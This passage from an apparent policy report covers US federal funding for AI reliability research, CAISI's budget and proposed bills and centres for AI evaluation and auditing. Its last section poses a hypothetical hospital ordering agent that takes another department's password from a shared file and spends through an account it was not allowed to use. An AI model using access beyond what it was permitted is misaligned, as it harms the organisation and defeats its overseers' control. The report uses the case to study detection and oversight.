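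TrojAI has reached researchers well beyond its contractors. Reese, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced more than 150 publications and that the Alan Turing Institute in the United Kingdom had used its data without taking part in the programme. He had an interest in describing TrojAI favourably, and publications do not show that any hospital or company runs safer systems. IARPA had also hoped to involve outside researchers more than it did, according to the final report.

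The newer programmes vary in how useful they are likely to be outside defence. AI Forge teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would let a company or hospital use it freely. CLARA's software is also expected to be open source, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. AIQ's mathematics would apply as well to medicine as to defence. SABER will probably contribute the least, although its general methods for combining attacks could help anyone who tests delivery robots or self-driving cars.

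People also carry knowledge out of these programmes. A professor who manages one can take what they learn back to a university, and the NIST staff who tested TrojAI's detectors work for a civilian agency. NIST's new evaluation programme, AITE, similarly combines hidden data with a public leaderboard.

However, when a programme ends, its tools lose the funding that kept them up to date. Attacks change quickly, so an old testbed can give false reassurance. NIST has kept some of TrojAI's work available and released more leftover models in 2025, though its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that some may be poorly trained. Keeping old data available is much cheaper than adding new attacks every few months, which would need a permanent team.

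## How much is spent, and who sets the research priorities?

The federal government publishes no total for its spending on AI reliability, robustness or safety. Agencies had about $2.4 billion for research mainly on AI in fiscal year 2025, or $4.2 billion including the AI parts of other projects, but they do not report how much of this went to those three areas. The sums that can be tied to particular bodies are much smaller. Congress gave CAISI, for example, at most $10 million for fiscal 2026.

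The White House has the most influence over what agencies study, while Congress decides how much money they get. In December 2026 the two disagreed widely on the budgets of NSF and NIST.

### AI research by agency

The best source is the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. NITRD, the interagency computing research programme behind the report, uses "core AI" for research mainly about AI and "AI crosscut" for the AI portion of research mainly about something else, such as robotics or cybersecurity.

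The table gives both counts in millions of dollars, with core AI first and the total including the crosscut second. The authorized sums are the ceilings in the 2020 Act.

| Agency | FY2024, budget authority | FY2025, authorized | FY2025, appropriated (estimate) | FY2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 41.6 / 52.2 | 93.7 | 47.1 / 55.5 | 47.8 / 54.1 |
| NSF | 550.0 / 824.9 | About 1,060 | 549.4 / 890.1 | 412.0 / 516.7 |
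| DOE, without its nuclear weapons agency | 291.6 / 407.5 | About 262 | 401.1 / 560.2 | 313.3 / 448.6 |
| NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency | 60.0 / 60.0 | None listed | 79.9 / 85.5 | 82.3 / 82.3 |
| DARPA | 322.3 (core only) | None | 323.9 (core only) | 241.8 (core only) |
| All agencies | 2,237.0 / 3,911.3 | No total | 2,357.4 / 4,191.3 | 1,834.0 / 2,822.8 |

None of these figures strictly measures spending. Budget authority is the legal power to commit money, which an agency may commit later or not at all. In fiscal 2025, NIST had about half of what the Act authorized for its AI work. DOE had more than the Act authorized, probably because its figure includes AI research outside the programme the Act describes.

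The last column shows what President Trump had requested a year before the council published it in May 2026. It was already out of date, because Congress had since passed the 2026 budgets for NSF and NIST. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the request would have cut the science agencies in the same spending bill by 24% to 57%, but Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion and NIST $1.85 billion. The request still indicates the administration's preferences. It would have cut NSF's funding for core AI research by 25% and for the rest of its computing research by 70%.

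The larger totals are a poor measure of research on AI itself. On the broad count, the National Institutes of Health was the biggest funder in fiscal 2025, with about $1.26 billion. More than three-quarters of that came from the crosscut, mostly from work on managing and analysing large datasets.

### Why there is no total for reliability

The council's tables don't show how much agencies spend on AI reliability. Agencies report one sum for each subject, such as AI, robotics or software quality, and reliability research can fall under any of them. The council lists "secure, dependable, and resilient" AI as an aim under AI, assured autonomy under networked physical systems, resilient AI under cybersecurity, and the reliability of autonomous machines under robotics.

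Agencies also have little reason to classify their research in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* explains that most federally funded research supports the funding agency's own mission. The money comes through nine of the 12 annual spending bills. The council's tables also have no separate row for IARPA, which takes part in the interagency programme, so a reader cannot find the cost of TrojAI there.

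An estimate therefore depends on what the estimator counts. Suppose a university receives $1 million to build an AI agent that places orders for the hospital pharmacy, and spends $200,000 of it testing whether the agent misreads reworded requests. The whole grant is AI research. An estimator could count none of it as reliability research because the main purpose was to build an agent, $200,000 because that much went to testing, or the full $1 million because a pharmacy can't use an unreliable agent.

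The same choice matters far more for whole agencies. NIST, NSF, DOE, NNSA and DARPA together had about $1.4 billion for core AI research in fiscal 2025. Guesses of 5% and 20% for the share that concerned reliability give totals of $70 million and $280 million.

Annual spending also looks higher if multi-year grants are counted in full when announced rather than spread over the life of the projects. The first $10.9 million in grants from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme equals about 2% of a year's core AI funding at NSF, but well under 1% a year when spread over the three or four years that the projects last.

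Spending of tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly at NIST, is easy to document. A total of a few hundred million is plausible but depends on assumptions like these. The government could produce a better estimate without many new procedures. Agencies already estimate how much of their robotics or cybersecurity research concerns AI, and they could estimate how much of their AI research concerns reliability in the same way.

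### CAISI: $10 million, $15 million or $55 million?

People quote very different budgets for CAISI, partly because some of the figures cover all of NIST's AI work.

| Sum | Fiscal year | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 | CAISI | Appropriated, as a maximum |
| About $15 million | 2026 | CAISI, with half of a $10 million loan | Appropriated and borrowed |
| $55 million | 2026 | NIST's AI research and measurement science | Appropriated, as a minimum |
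| $51 million | 2025 | NIST's AI budget line | Appropriated |
| $38.2 million | 2025 | NIST's AI budget line | Obligated |
| $56 million | 2026 | NIST's AI budget line, including CAISI | Appropriated |
| $27 million | 2027 | CAISI | Requested |
| $73 million | 2027 | NIST's AI budget line, including CAISI | Requested |

The $10 million and the $55 million both come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the law gives the statement the same weight in allocating funds as one from a House-Senate conference committee. NIST therefore has to spend at least $55 million on AI, but could give CAISI less than $10 million. Headlines that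 give the sum as $55 million, such as Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, make the safety budget look several times larger than CAISI's share.

The $15 million includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the loan was $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. It was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, developing best practices and doing related research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration in 2025 for "IT modernization", which is probably the first part of the loan.

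For 2027, the administration has requested a $16 million increase for CAISI, which would raise its budget to $27 million from what NIST describes as an $11 million base. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a later set of slides, gives $28 million. The difference seems to come from how the two documents treat inflation. The formal request adds about $1 million to NIST's whole AI line for rising costs and counts CAISI's increase separately, while the slides attribute the full $17 million increase to CAISI. Both totals exceed the $20 million a year that the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize.

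About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST says it would publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the extra money and four without it. Even four would be hard to reach if the reported halt to CAISI's publications continued.

The rest of NIST's AI work, including most of its research on reliability, would get no increase beyond inflation. More money might not help immediately. In fiscal 2025 NIST obligated, or legally committed, only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI. It had 81 positions for this work but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. It expected to obligate $70 million in 2026, which it could do only by using money left over from earlier years.

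### Who sets the priorities?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president, leads coordination between agencies, and helps the Office of Management and Budget review research budgets. Michael Kratsios directs OSTP and chairs the National Science and Technology Council. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). That post lets him give confidential advice and does not require Senate confirmation.

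OSTP's influence comes mainly through the annual budget process, since the agencies hold most of the research money. OSTP and the budget office issue a yearly memo on research priorities. NIST then drafts a request, the Commerce Department checks it against departmental and administration priorities, and the budget office reviews it again before the president sends it to Congress. A NIST scientist who wanted a large new programme on agent reliability would have to persuade people at each stage.

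The AI Action Plan and the national strategic plan that the 2020 Act requires are both supposed to guide the choice of AI research. The Action Plan seems to matter more at present. In the supplement, which is also the progress report that the Act requires, the council refers to the Action Plan repeatedly but never cites the strategic plan.

The council describes the 2026 research request as supporting the Action Plan, but Trump sent the request to Congress in May 2025, two months before the plan came out. The plan therefore cannot have been the reason for the administration's choices in the request, though it may have confirmed them.

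Three of the council's six priorities for AI research relate to reliability. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes making them easier to interpret, control and steer. Another is standards, benchmarks and evaluation. The third, next-generation AI, includes efforts to make systems more robust. The other three priorities are cooperation between people and AI, access to data and testbeds, and partnerships. The council does not give a separate budget for any of the six, so an agency could follow the list while spending almost nothing on reliability.

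The Action Plan's most direct recommendation on the subject led to DARPA's AI Forge programme. As the Institute for Progress points out, the plan tells agencies what they "should" do and is not legally binding. The plan also provided no funding of its own. CAISI is formally a partner in AI Forge, but the Institute for Progress estimates that even with $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request, CAISI would lack the staff to collaborate with DARPA.

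Congress can also set priorities by attaching instructions to funding. Besides the sums for NIST, it set aside $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource pilot and told NSF to distribute funds fairly among its basic research directorates. Such instructions also limit the ability of NIST's leaders to move money from the agency's laboratories to CAISI, which the Institute for Progress argues they could do. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 law bars agencies from shifting funds away from any programme named in the statement unless the appropriations committees approve.

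Officials can shape research priorities by canceling grants as well as by choosing what to fund. The White House budget office has proposed rules that would make it easier to end grants midway and would give political considerations more weight than peer review, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Congress has temporarily blocked the rules. If they took effect, officials could redirect NSF's reliability research without changing its budget.

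### The 2027 requests and the December deadline

By 30 November 2026, two months into fiscal year 2027, none of the year's 12 spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The table shows total budgets in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Harvard University's comparison, but those for the NIST laboratories come from Gates and Szakal and exclude local projects requested by members of Congress.

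| Agency | FY2026, appropriated | FY2027, requested | FY2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |
| NIST | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |
| NIST laboratories only | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| DOE Office of Science | 8,400 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| DARPA | 4,378 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

The administration proposes the most drastic cut for NSF, requesting less than half of its 2026 budget. The House committee's version would cut NSF's main research account by 10% and provide nothing for its separate education account. AI research might be cut less than these totals suggest, because the administration promises in its budget document to maintain AI research "at key agencies" (quoted in Government Executive, 2026).

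Excluding local projects, Trump's request would cut NIST's budget by about 28%. The total cut is 54% because the request would also end local projects that received $663 million in 2026. AI is the only NIST programme that would grow, while cybersecurity and basic measurement research would shrink. The House committee would give NIST more than Trump requested overall, but slightly less for its laboratories. To fund CAISI's full increase within that sum, Congress or NIST would have to cut other laboratory work slightly more than Trump proposed.

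A stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September keeps agencies running until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) lets agencies continue projects from fiscal 2026 at the same rate. At $10 million a year, CAISI would get about $2 million for the first 72 days of the new fiscal year. It also gets no new loan money, since the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless NIST had unspent funds or found a replacement, CAISI entered the year with a third less than the $15 million it had before.

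By 3 December Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House had suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Either date would leave the decision to the new Democratic majorities (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). That probably improves NSF's prospects. But CAISI cannot count on the extra $16 million until Congress passes a full-year bill or makes an exception in a stopgap.

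## What new centres have been proposed?

By early December 2026, none of the proposals for a new or enlarged AI centre had become law. Three come from memos published by the Federation of American Scientists: a much larger CAISI, a national AI laboratory working alongside it, and a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI companies. Bills in Congress would establish CAISI by statute, have the Commerce Department license private auditors, or set up compulsory testing at DOE. The proposed operating budgets range from $20 million to $155 million a year.

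### CAISI+

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written in mid-2025, proposes to turn CAISI into CAISI+. It would stay within NIST and have separate directorates for evaluation, research and emergencies. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. The researchers would carry out and fund work on alignment, control and security.

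The emergency directorate would give CAISI+ much better access to the president than CAISI has. By law, its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. For example, if a company reported that one of its models had escaped from a test environment, the director could convene those committees without first going through NIST and the Commerce Department.

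Although its title mentions reliability, the memo proposes that the centre concentrate on large-scale risks. Testing a hospital pharmacy's ordering agent would fall outside that mandate. The pharmacy might still benefit if the centre's research showed developers how to make models follow instructions more consistently.

CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff, recruited under special hiring rules. It would also need its own secure computers, because some tests require a full copy of the model and a foreign government might try to steal it. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough. Meta used 16,000 chips to train one of its 2024 models, so the facility would be small by industry standards.

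Security would be harder to provide. The memo calls for the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, in a facility with no connection to outside networks. It reports that neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own systems are secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new security research as well as construction. Without such a facility, the risk of theft would be too high for CAISI+ to hold copies of the most capable models, which would severely limit its tests.

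DOE's laboratories would provide extra computing for less sensitive work, and classified facilities until the secure site was ready. IAPS's summary, also called *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives other departments a larger role, with DOE and the Defense Department providing access to facilities for top-secret work that Commerce cannot originate. IAPS also recommends exempting sensitive commercial information held by CAISI from disclosure under freedom of information law.

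The memo estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It proposes that Congress authorize the centre for five years, for a total of $490 million to $1.05 billion. Even the lower annual operating estimate is nearly seven times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026. The Government Accountability Office would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would assess its science.

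At first, CAISI+ would rely on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does. The memo asks the White House to study whether it needs further powers, such as compulsory incident reports backed by subpoenas, guaranteed access to models, or oversight of large computing facilities. It does not ask Congress to grant them immediately.

Under the memo's timetable, work on the secure facility would start within six months and the centre would reach full capacity by early 2027. CAISI's current budget is far too small for that plan.

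### A National AI Laboratory

CAISI+ would be a government office, so it would need exemptions from federal hiring rules to compete for researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC instead. A university or non-profit could run the National AI Laboratory (NAIL) for the Commerce Department and hire staff outside the civil service. According to the memo, people joining AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much as the cap.

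NAIL would study how to measure AI models so that test results predict performance on real tasks. It would turn the methods into benchmarks for international standards, test American and foreign models for security weaknesses, and research interpretability, robustness and control. It would also advise Commerce on whether particular models or hardware need export controls.

This mandate is closer to the pharmacy's problem than CAISI+'s mandate is. According to the memo, companies need to know, for example, whether a medical assistant will make harmful recommendations and whether an agent will misspend someone's money.

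CAISI would oversee the laboratory and keep its role in coordinating standards and technical policy within the government. Federal rules require an FFRDC's sponsor to have enough expertise to judge its work, and under the memo's proposal CAISI would provide that expertise. Commerce would set research goals, and the laboratory would have considerable freedom in how to reach them. For example, Commerce might ask for a way to predict how often agents misread reworded requests, and the laboratory could decide whether to build a benchmark or study the models' internal computations. Staff could also move between CAISI and the laboratory.

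The memo describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full laboratory's size to that of the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that works mainly for the Defense Department and has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

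The comparison probably understates the full laboratory's cost. The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings and equipment as well as pay. NAIL is meant to attract researchers whom AI companies also want, and it would need millions of dollars' worth of computing each year. The CAISI+ estimates come to between about $840,000 and $1 million per technical employee, though they also cover other staff and secure computing. With $130 million a year, NAIL would therefore probably employ far fewer than 700 people.

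Commerce could begin without a new statute, but it would need money from Congress. It would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, have the White House's procurement office review the plan, and choose an organization to run the laboratory. The memo argues that existing bodies cannot meet the need because the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence and NIST's existing FFRDC on cybersecurity. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, so a laboratory announced in January 2027 might open in mid-2028.

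### A clearinghouse for auditors

A third memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would have a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the private evaluator. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is critical.

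The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditing firms and accredit those that meet them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. The memo compares this with financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. Unlike public companies, which must have their accounts audited, AI companies could stay out of the fee scheme.

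Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which stopped courts from deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. They still want Congress to give agencies a meaningful role in overseeing the auditors.

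Their claim that AI safety evidence comes "entirely" from companies and the evaluators those companies select is too strong. CAISI also tests models, though it has published little about unreleased American models.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is the most modest of the current proposals, and the only one here that a committee has approved in this Congress. The text dated 16 June 2026, two days before the bill's introduction, would establish CAISI within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name has the same initials as the old one, "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", which a clerical provision at the end of the bill still uses, apparently by mistake.

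The centre would continue to test models under voluntary agreements. The bill would let it conduct classified evaluations as well as the unclassified ones it leads now. It would test American systems and those of foreign adversaries, study attacks such as prompt injection and model theft, and compare progress in different countries. Within 180 days, it would have to define the "frontier systems" the law covers.

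The proposed centre would give reliability a firmer place than CAISI's current mandate does. It would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards for the security and reliability of AI systems, including robustness and interpretability. It would also have to run a research programme to measure what AI systems can and cannot do over time. The director would have to avoid unnecessarily duplicating the AI work that NIST already does under an earlier law.

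The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and would take part in any White House process on AI policy. This role is much weaker than the one proposed for CAISI+, whose director could call emergency meetings. The Secretary of Commerce would still appoint the director, and the bill does not set a fixed term or limit the reasons for dismissal. The bill would therefore do little to prevent another rapid change of leadership.

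The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, less than a third of the lowest operating estimate for CAISI+. The law would expire five years after enactment. If enacted in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, early in the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money.

The staffing limit is ambiguous. One paragraph lets the Secretary appoint whatever officers and employees the centre needs. The next lets the Secretary hire technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but caps appointments "under this subsection" at 15. The subsection contains both paragraphs, so a literal reading would limit the whole centre to 15 new appointments. The drafters more likely meant the limit to apply only to the technical experts, and Congress could make that clear by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

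The vice president's salary is about one and a half times the usual ceiling on civil service pay. Paying that much would help with recruitment, but it is less than many new PhDs earn, according to the NAIL memo.

Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so publication could halt again. The bill also bars the centre from publishing information provided by a developer unless the developer consents. It does not specify whether this restriction covers the scores CAISI produces when it tests an unreleased model provided by a company, so a cautious lawyer might advise asking for the company's consent.

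The bill would also let the Secretary commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either by placing it in another agency within Commerce or by making it an agency itself. The study would recommend what powers and funding the centre needs, but it need not consider a move to DOE. The bill expressly gives the director no power to regulate or enforce rules, and it bars federal, state and local governments from regulating developers with information those developers provide.

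In late November the bill was still waiting for a vote of the full House.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft, which Cybersecurity Dive says is 269 pages long, also covers the workforce, cybersecurity, testbeds and the National AI Research Resource.

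The draft would establish CAISI within the Commerce Department, under its existing name, and give it 27 duties. They range from testing American and foreign AI systems to detecting AI-generated content and listing occupations that need more AI training. Several directly concern reliability, including working with industry on the subject, testing whether existing evaluation methods work, and documenting tools for measuring reliability, accuracy and robustness.

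The greatest change would be CAISI's power over private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. An auditor would need a licence from CAISI's director. To get one, it would have to show it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. The director could revoke the licence if the auditor broke the rules or its methods became obsolete.

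Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed auditor if they had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to do so within a year of the law's enactment and every six months afterwards. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own published safety plan and whether the plan was adequate. CAISI would receive the reports, could order extra audits, and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

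The draft would also require developers to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days. A company that broke the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. CAISI would thus become part of an enforcement system, although the Attorney General would bring the cases.

The audits would cover only catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control. A pharmacy agent that ordered the wrong drug and injured ten patients would fall outside the definition.

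An auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $1 billion in benefits but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the model would pass a simple cost-benefit test. If the chance were one in ten, the expected damage would be $5 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions. Licensing auditors would therefore increase the need for measurement research.

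The draft authorizes $100 million a year for this work for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, which is within the estimated range of operating costs for CAISI+. CAISI could also charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs, and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. It could hire specially paid experts without the limit of 15 that H.R. 9363 sets.

The centre's statutory basis would expire after three years. Companies would have a year to arrange their first audit, so the system might run for only two years before Congress had to renew it.

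The confidentiality rules could also hinder enforcement. They bar governments from regulating a company on the basis of information it shares with the centre under the centre's listed duties, which include reviewing audits and referring violations. A company could therefore argue that the Attorney General cannot use an audit report against it. The sponsors would need to fix this before the enforcement system could work reliably.

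### The FRONTIER Act

The draft remained a discussion document, but the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of it into a bill. They introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, responsible for licensing auditors. The June draft had given that job to CAISI's director.

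The bill also separates two tasks that the draft had given to the same licensed auditor. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while an assessment judges whether the plan is good enough. If a hospital's plan required a pharmacist to approve every opioid order, a compliance audit would check whether each order had been approved. An assessment would examine whether a pharmacist who approves 200 orders an hour is an adequate safeguard.

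| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Published safety plan and yearly compliance audit | Required | Required |
| Assessment by a licensed auditor | Not required | Required |

A company with revenue of $600 million in its latest year and $1 billion over three years, and with $2 billion in development spending, would therefore have needed a licensed auditor under the June draft but not under the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, one of the co-sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act before the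 rules could cover a smaller company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

Under the draft, an auditor would have lost its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, even if the company had ignored its warnings. The FRONTIER Act would let the auditor keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident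 reporting and add disclosures and audits for companies that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

### Two Senate proposals

The Future of AI Innovation Act was first written to establish the original AI Safety Institute in law. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in April 2024. It would have authorized the institute, housed at NIST, to develop measurements, evaluations and voluntary standards, but not to regulate. It would also have had NIST, NSF and DOE cooperate on testbeds, and created prize competitions and international research partnerships.

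The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but that Congress ended without enacting it, and no later version had become law by early December 2026. Some of the bill's ideas reappeared in the Great American AI Act draft, which has sections on testbeds, international coalitions, public data and research competitions.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead have DOE run a compulsory programme for testing advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and supply information on request before they could release a covered system. Those that broke the rules would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

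DOE would test for risks such as loss of control and misuse by adversaries, then use the results to propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. CAISI could continue to offer voluntary tests, but DOE would have the main power to examine models. This bill, too, had not become law by early December 2026.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

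On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer described the newest proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), which is still an outline. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety plans, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outside party would check each developer's work.

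The government could impose civil penalties and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. No other proposal described here explicitly includes a power to stop a model already in use. States could adopt stronger protections. When they announced the outline, the sponsors did not name the agency that would exercise these powers, give CAISI a role or propose a budget. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the bill's text.

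### What happens in January 2027

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. H.R. 9363 has the best chance of passing before then because its committee work is done, though the Senate would also have to approve it in the few weeks left. Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer belong to the party that will control both chambers in January, so they should find it easier to get a hearing for their versions.

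The table compares the proposals' main functions. A dash means that a function is not among them.

| Proposal | Host | Research | Testing of models | Private auditors | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | NIST | Alignment, control and security | Yes, some in its own secure facility | – | Voluntary at first, with a study of further powers |
| National AI Laboratory | Contractor working for Commerce | Measurement, interpretability and robustness | Yes, including rapid tests | – | None |
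| Evaluation clearinghouse | Federal clearinghouse | – | Through auditors | Accredits and assigns them | Companies opt in to fees |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | Measurement of capabilities and limitations | Yes | – | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce (CAISI) | Capabilities, risks and test methods | Yes | Licenses them | Compulsory audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce (new Under Secretary) | – | Through auditors | Licenses them | Compulsory safety plans and audits |
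| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024 text) | NIST | Measurement and testbeds | Yes | – | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | DOE | – | Yes | – | Compulsory testing before release |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not announced | – | – | Outside checks on developers | Penalties and emergency power to stop a model |

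## How would a new centre divide the work with CAISI?

CAISI is best placed to run tests that need confidential access to companies' models, because it already has the agreements and staff. A new centre would add most by studying why models fail, since that work takes years and CAISI has few people to do it. The possible arrangements differ mainly in how reliably reports of a failure would pass between the people who find it, those who could explain it and those who should warn buyers.

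### A pharmacy agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose the hospital from the first section belongs to the federal government, and its ordering agent may buy only through the pharmacy's account. In one order out of 500, the agent reaches the account's spending limit, finds the surgery department's password in a shared file, and buys the rest of the drugs through surgery's account. Nobody has attacked the agent. The drugs arrive, so the order would pass a test that checks only the final result.

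If 50 federal hospitals use the same agent, each places 100 orders a day, and the agent breaks its limits on one order in 500, there will be about ten violations a day. But each hospital will see only one every five days or so, and may mistake it for a clerical error. The pattern will be visible only if somebody collects the hospitals' reports.

A tester who runs 500 simulated orders has about a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance. To measure the failure rate with a standard error of a fifth of the rate, the tester needs to see about 25 failures, which takes about 12,500 orders. These figures assume that the simulated orders resemble real ones and that failures are independent.

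Explaining the failure is a different job. The developer may have rewarded the agent during training for completing orders and never penalized it for how it completed them. Only the developer can change the training, but any hospital that is told to remove passwords from shared files can do so the same afternoon.

The table shows how the work would probably be divided under four arrangements. It is partly guesswork, because the existing proposals specify who may test models in much more detail than who must share findings.

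| Task | Larger CAISI within NIST | Contractor-run laboratory beside CAISI | Research centre under NSF or DOE | CAISI outside NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | CAISI | The laboratory, with CAISI arranging access | CAISI | CAISI |
| Measure its rate | CAISI | The laboratory | CAISI, with the centre's methods | CAISI |
| Fund research on the cause | CAISI | Commerce, through the laboratory | The centre | NSF, DARPA and DOE, as now |
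| Write the guidance | CAISI and the rest of NIST | CAISI, with the laboratory's advice | CAISI and the rest of NIST | NIST, with CAISI's findings |
| Warn federal buyers | CAISI, through GSA | CAISI, through GSA | CAISI, through GSA | CAISI, if its agreement with GSA moves too |
| Where the case could be dropped | When staff choose what to work on | When the laboratory reports to CAISI | When CAISI and the researchers exchange information | When CAISI and NIST exchange information |

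### Enlarging CAISI

A larger CAISI could handle the whole case itself. The tester who saw the agent take the password could talk directly to the person studying the cause and the person drafting the guidance.

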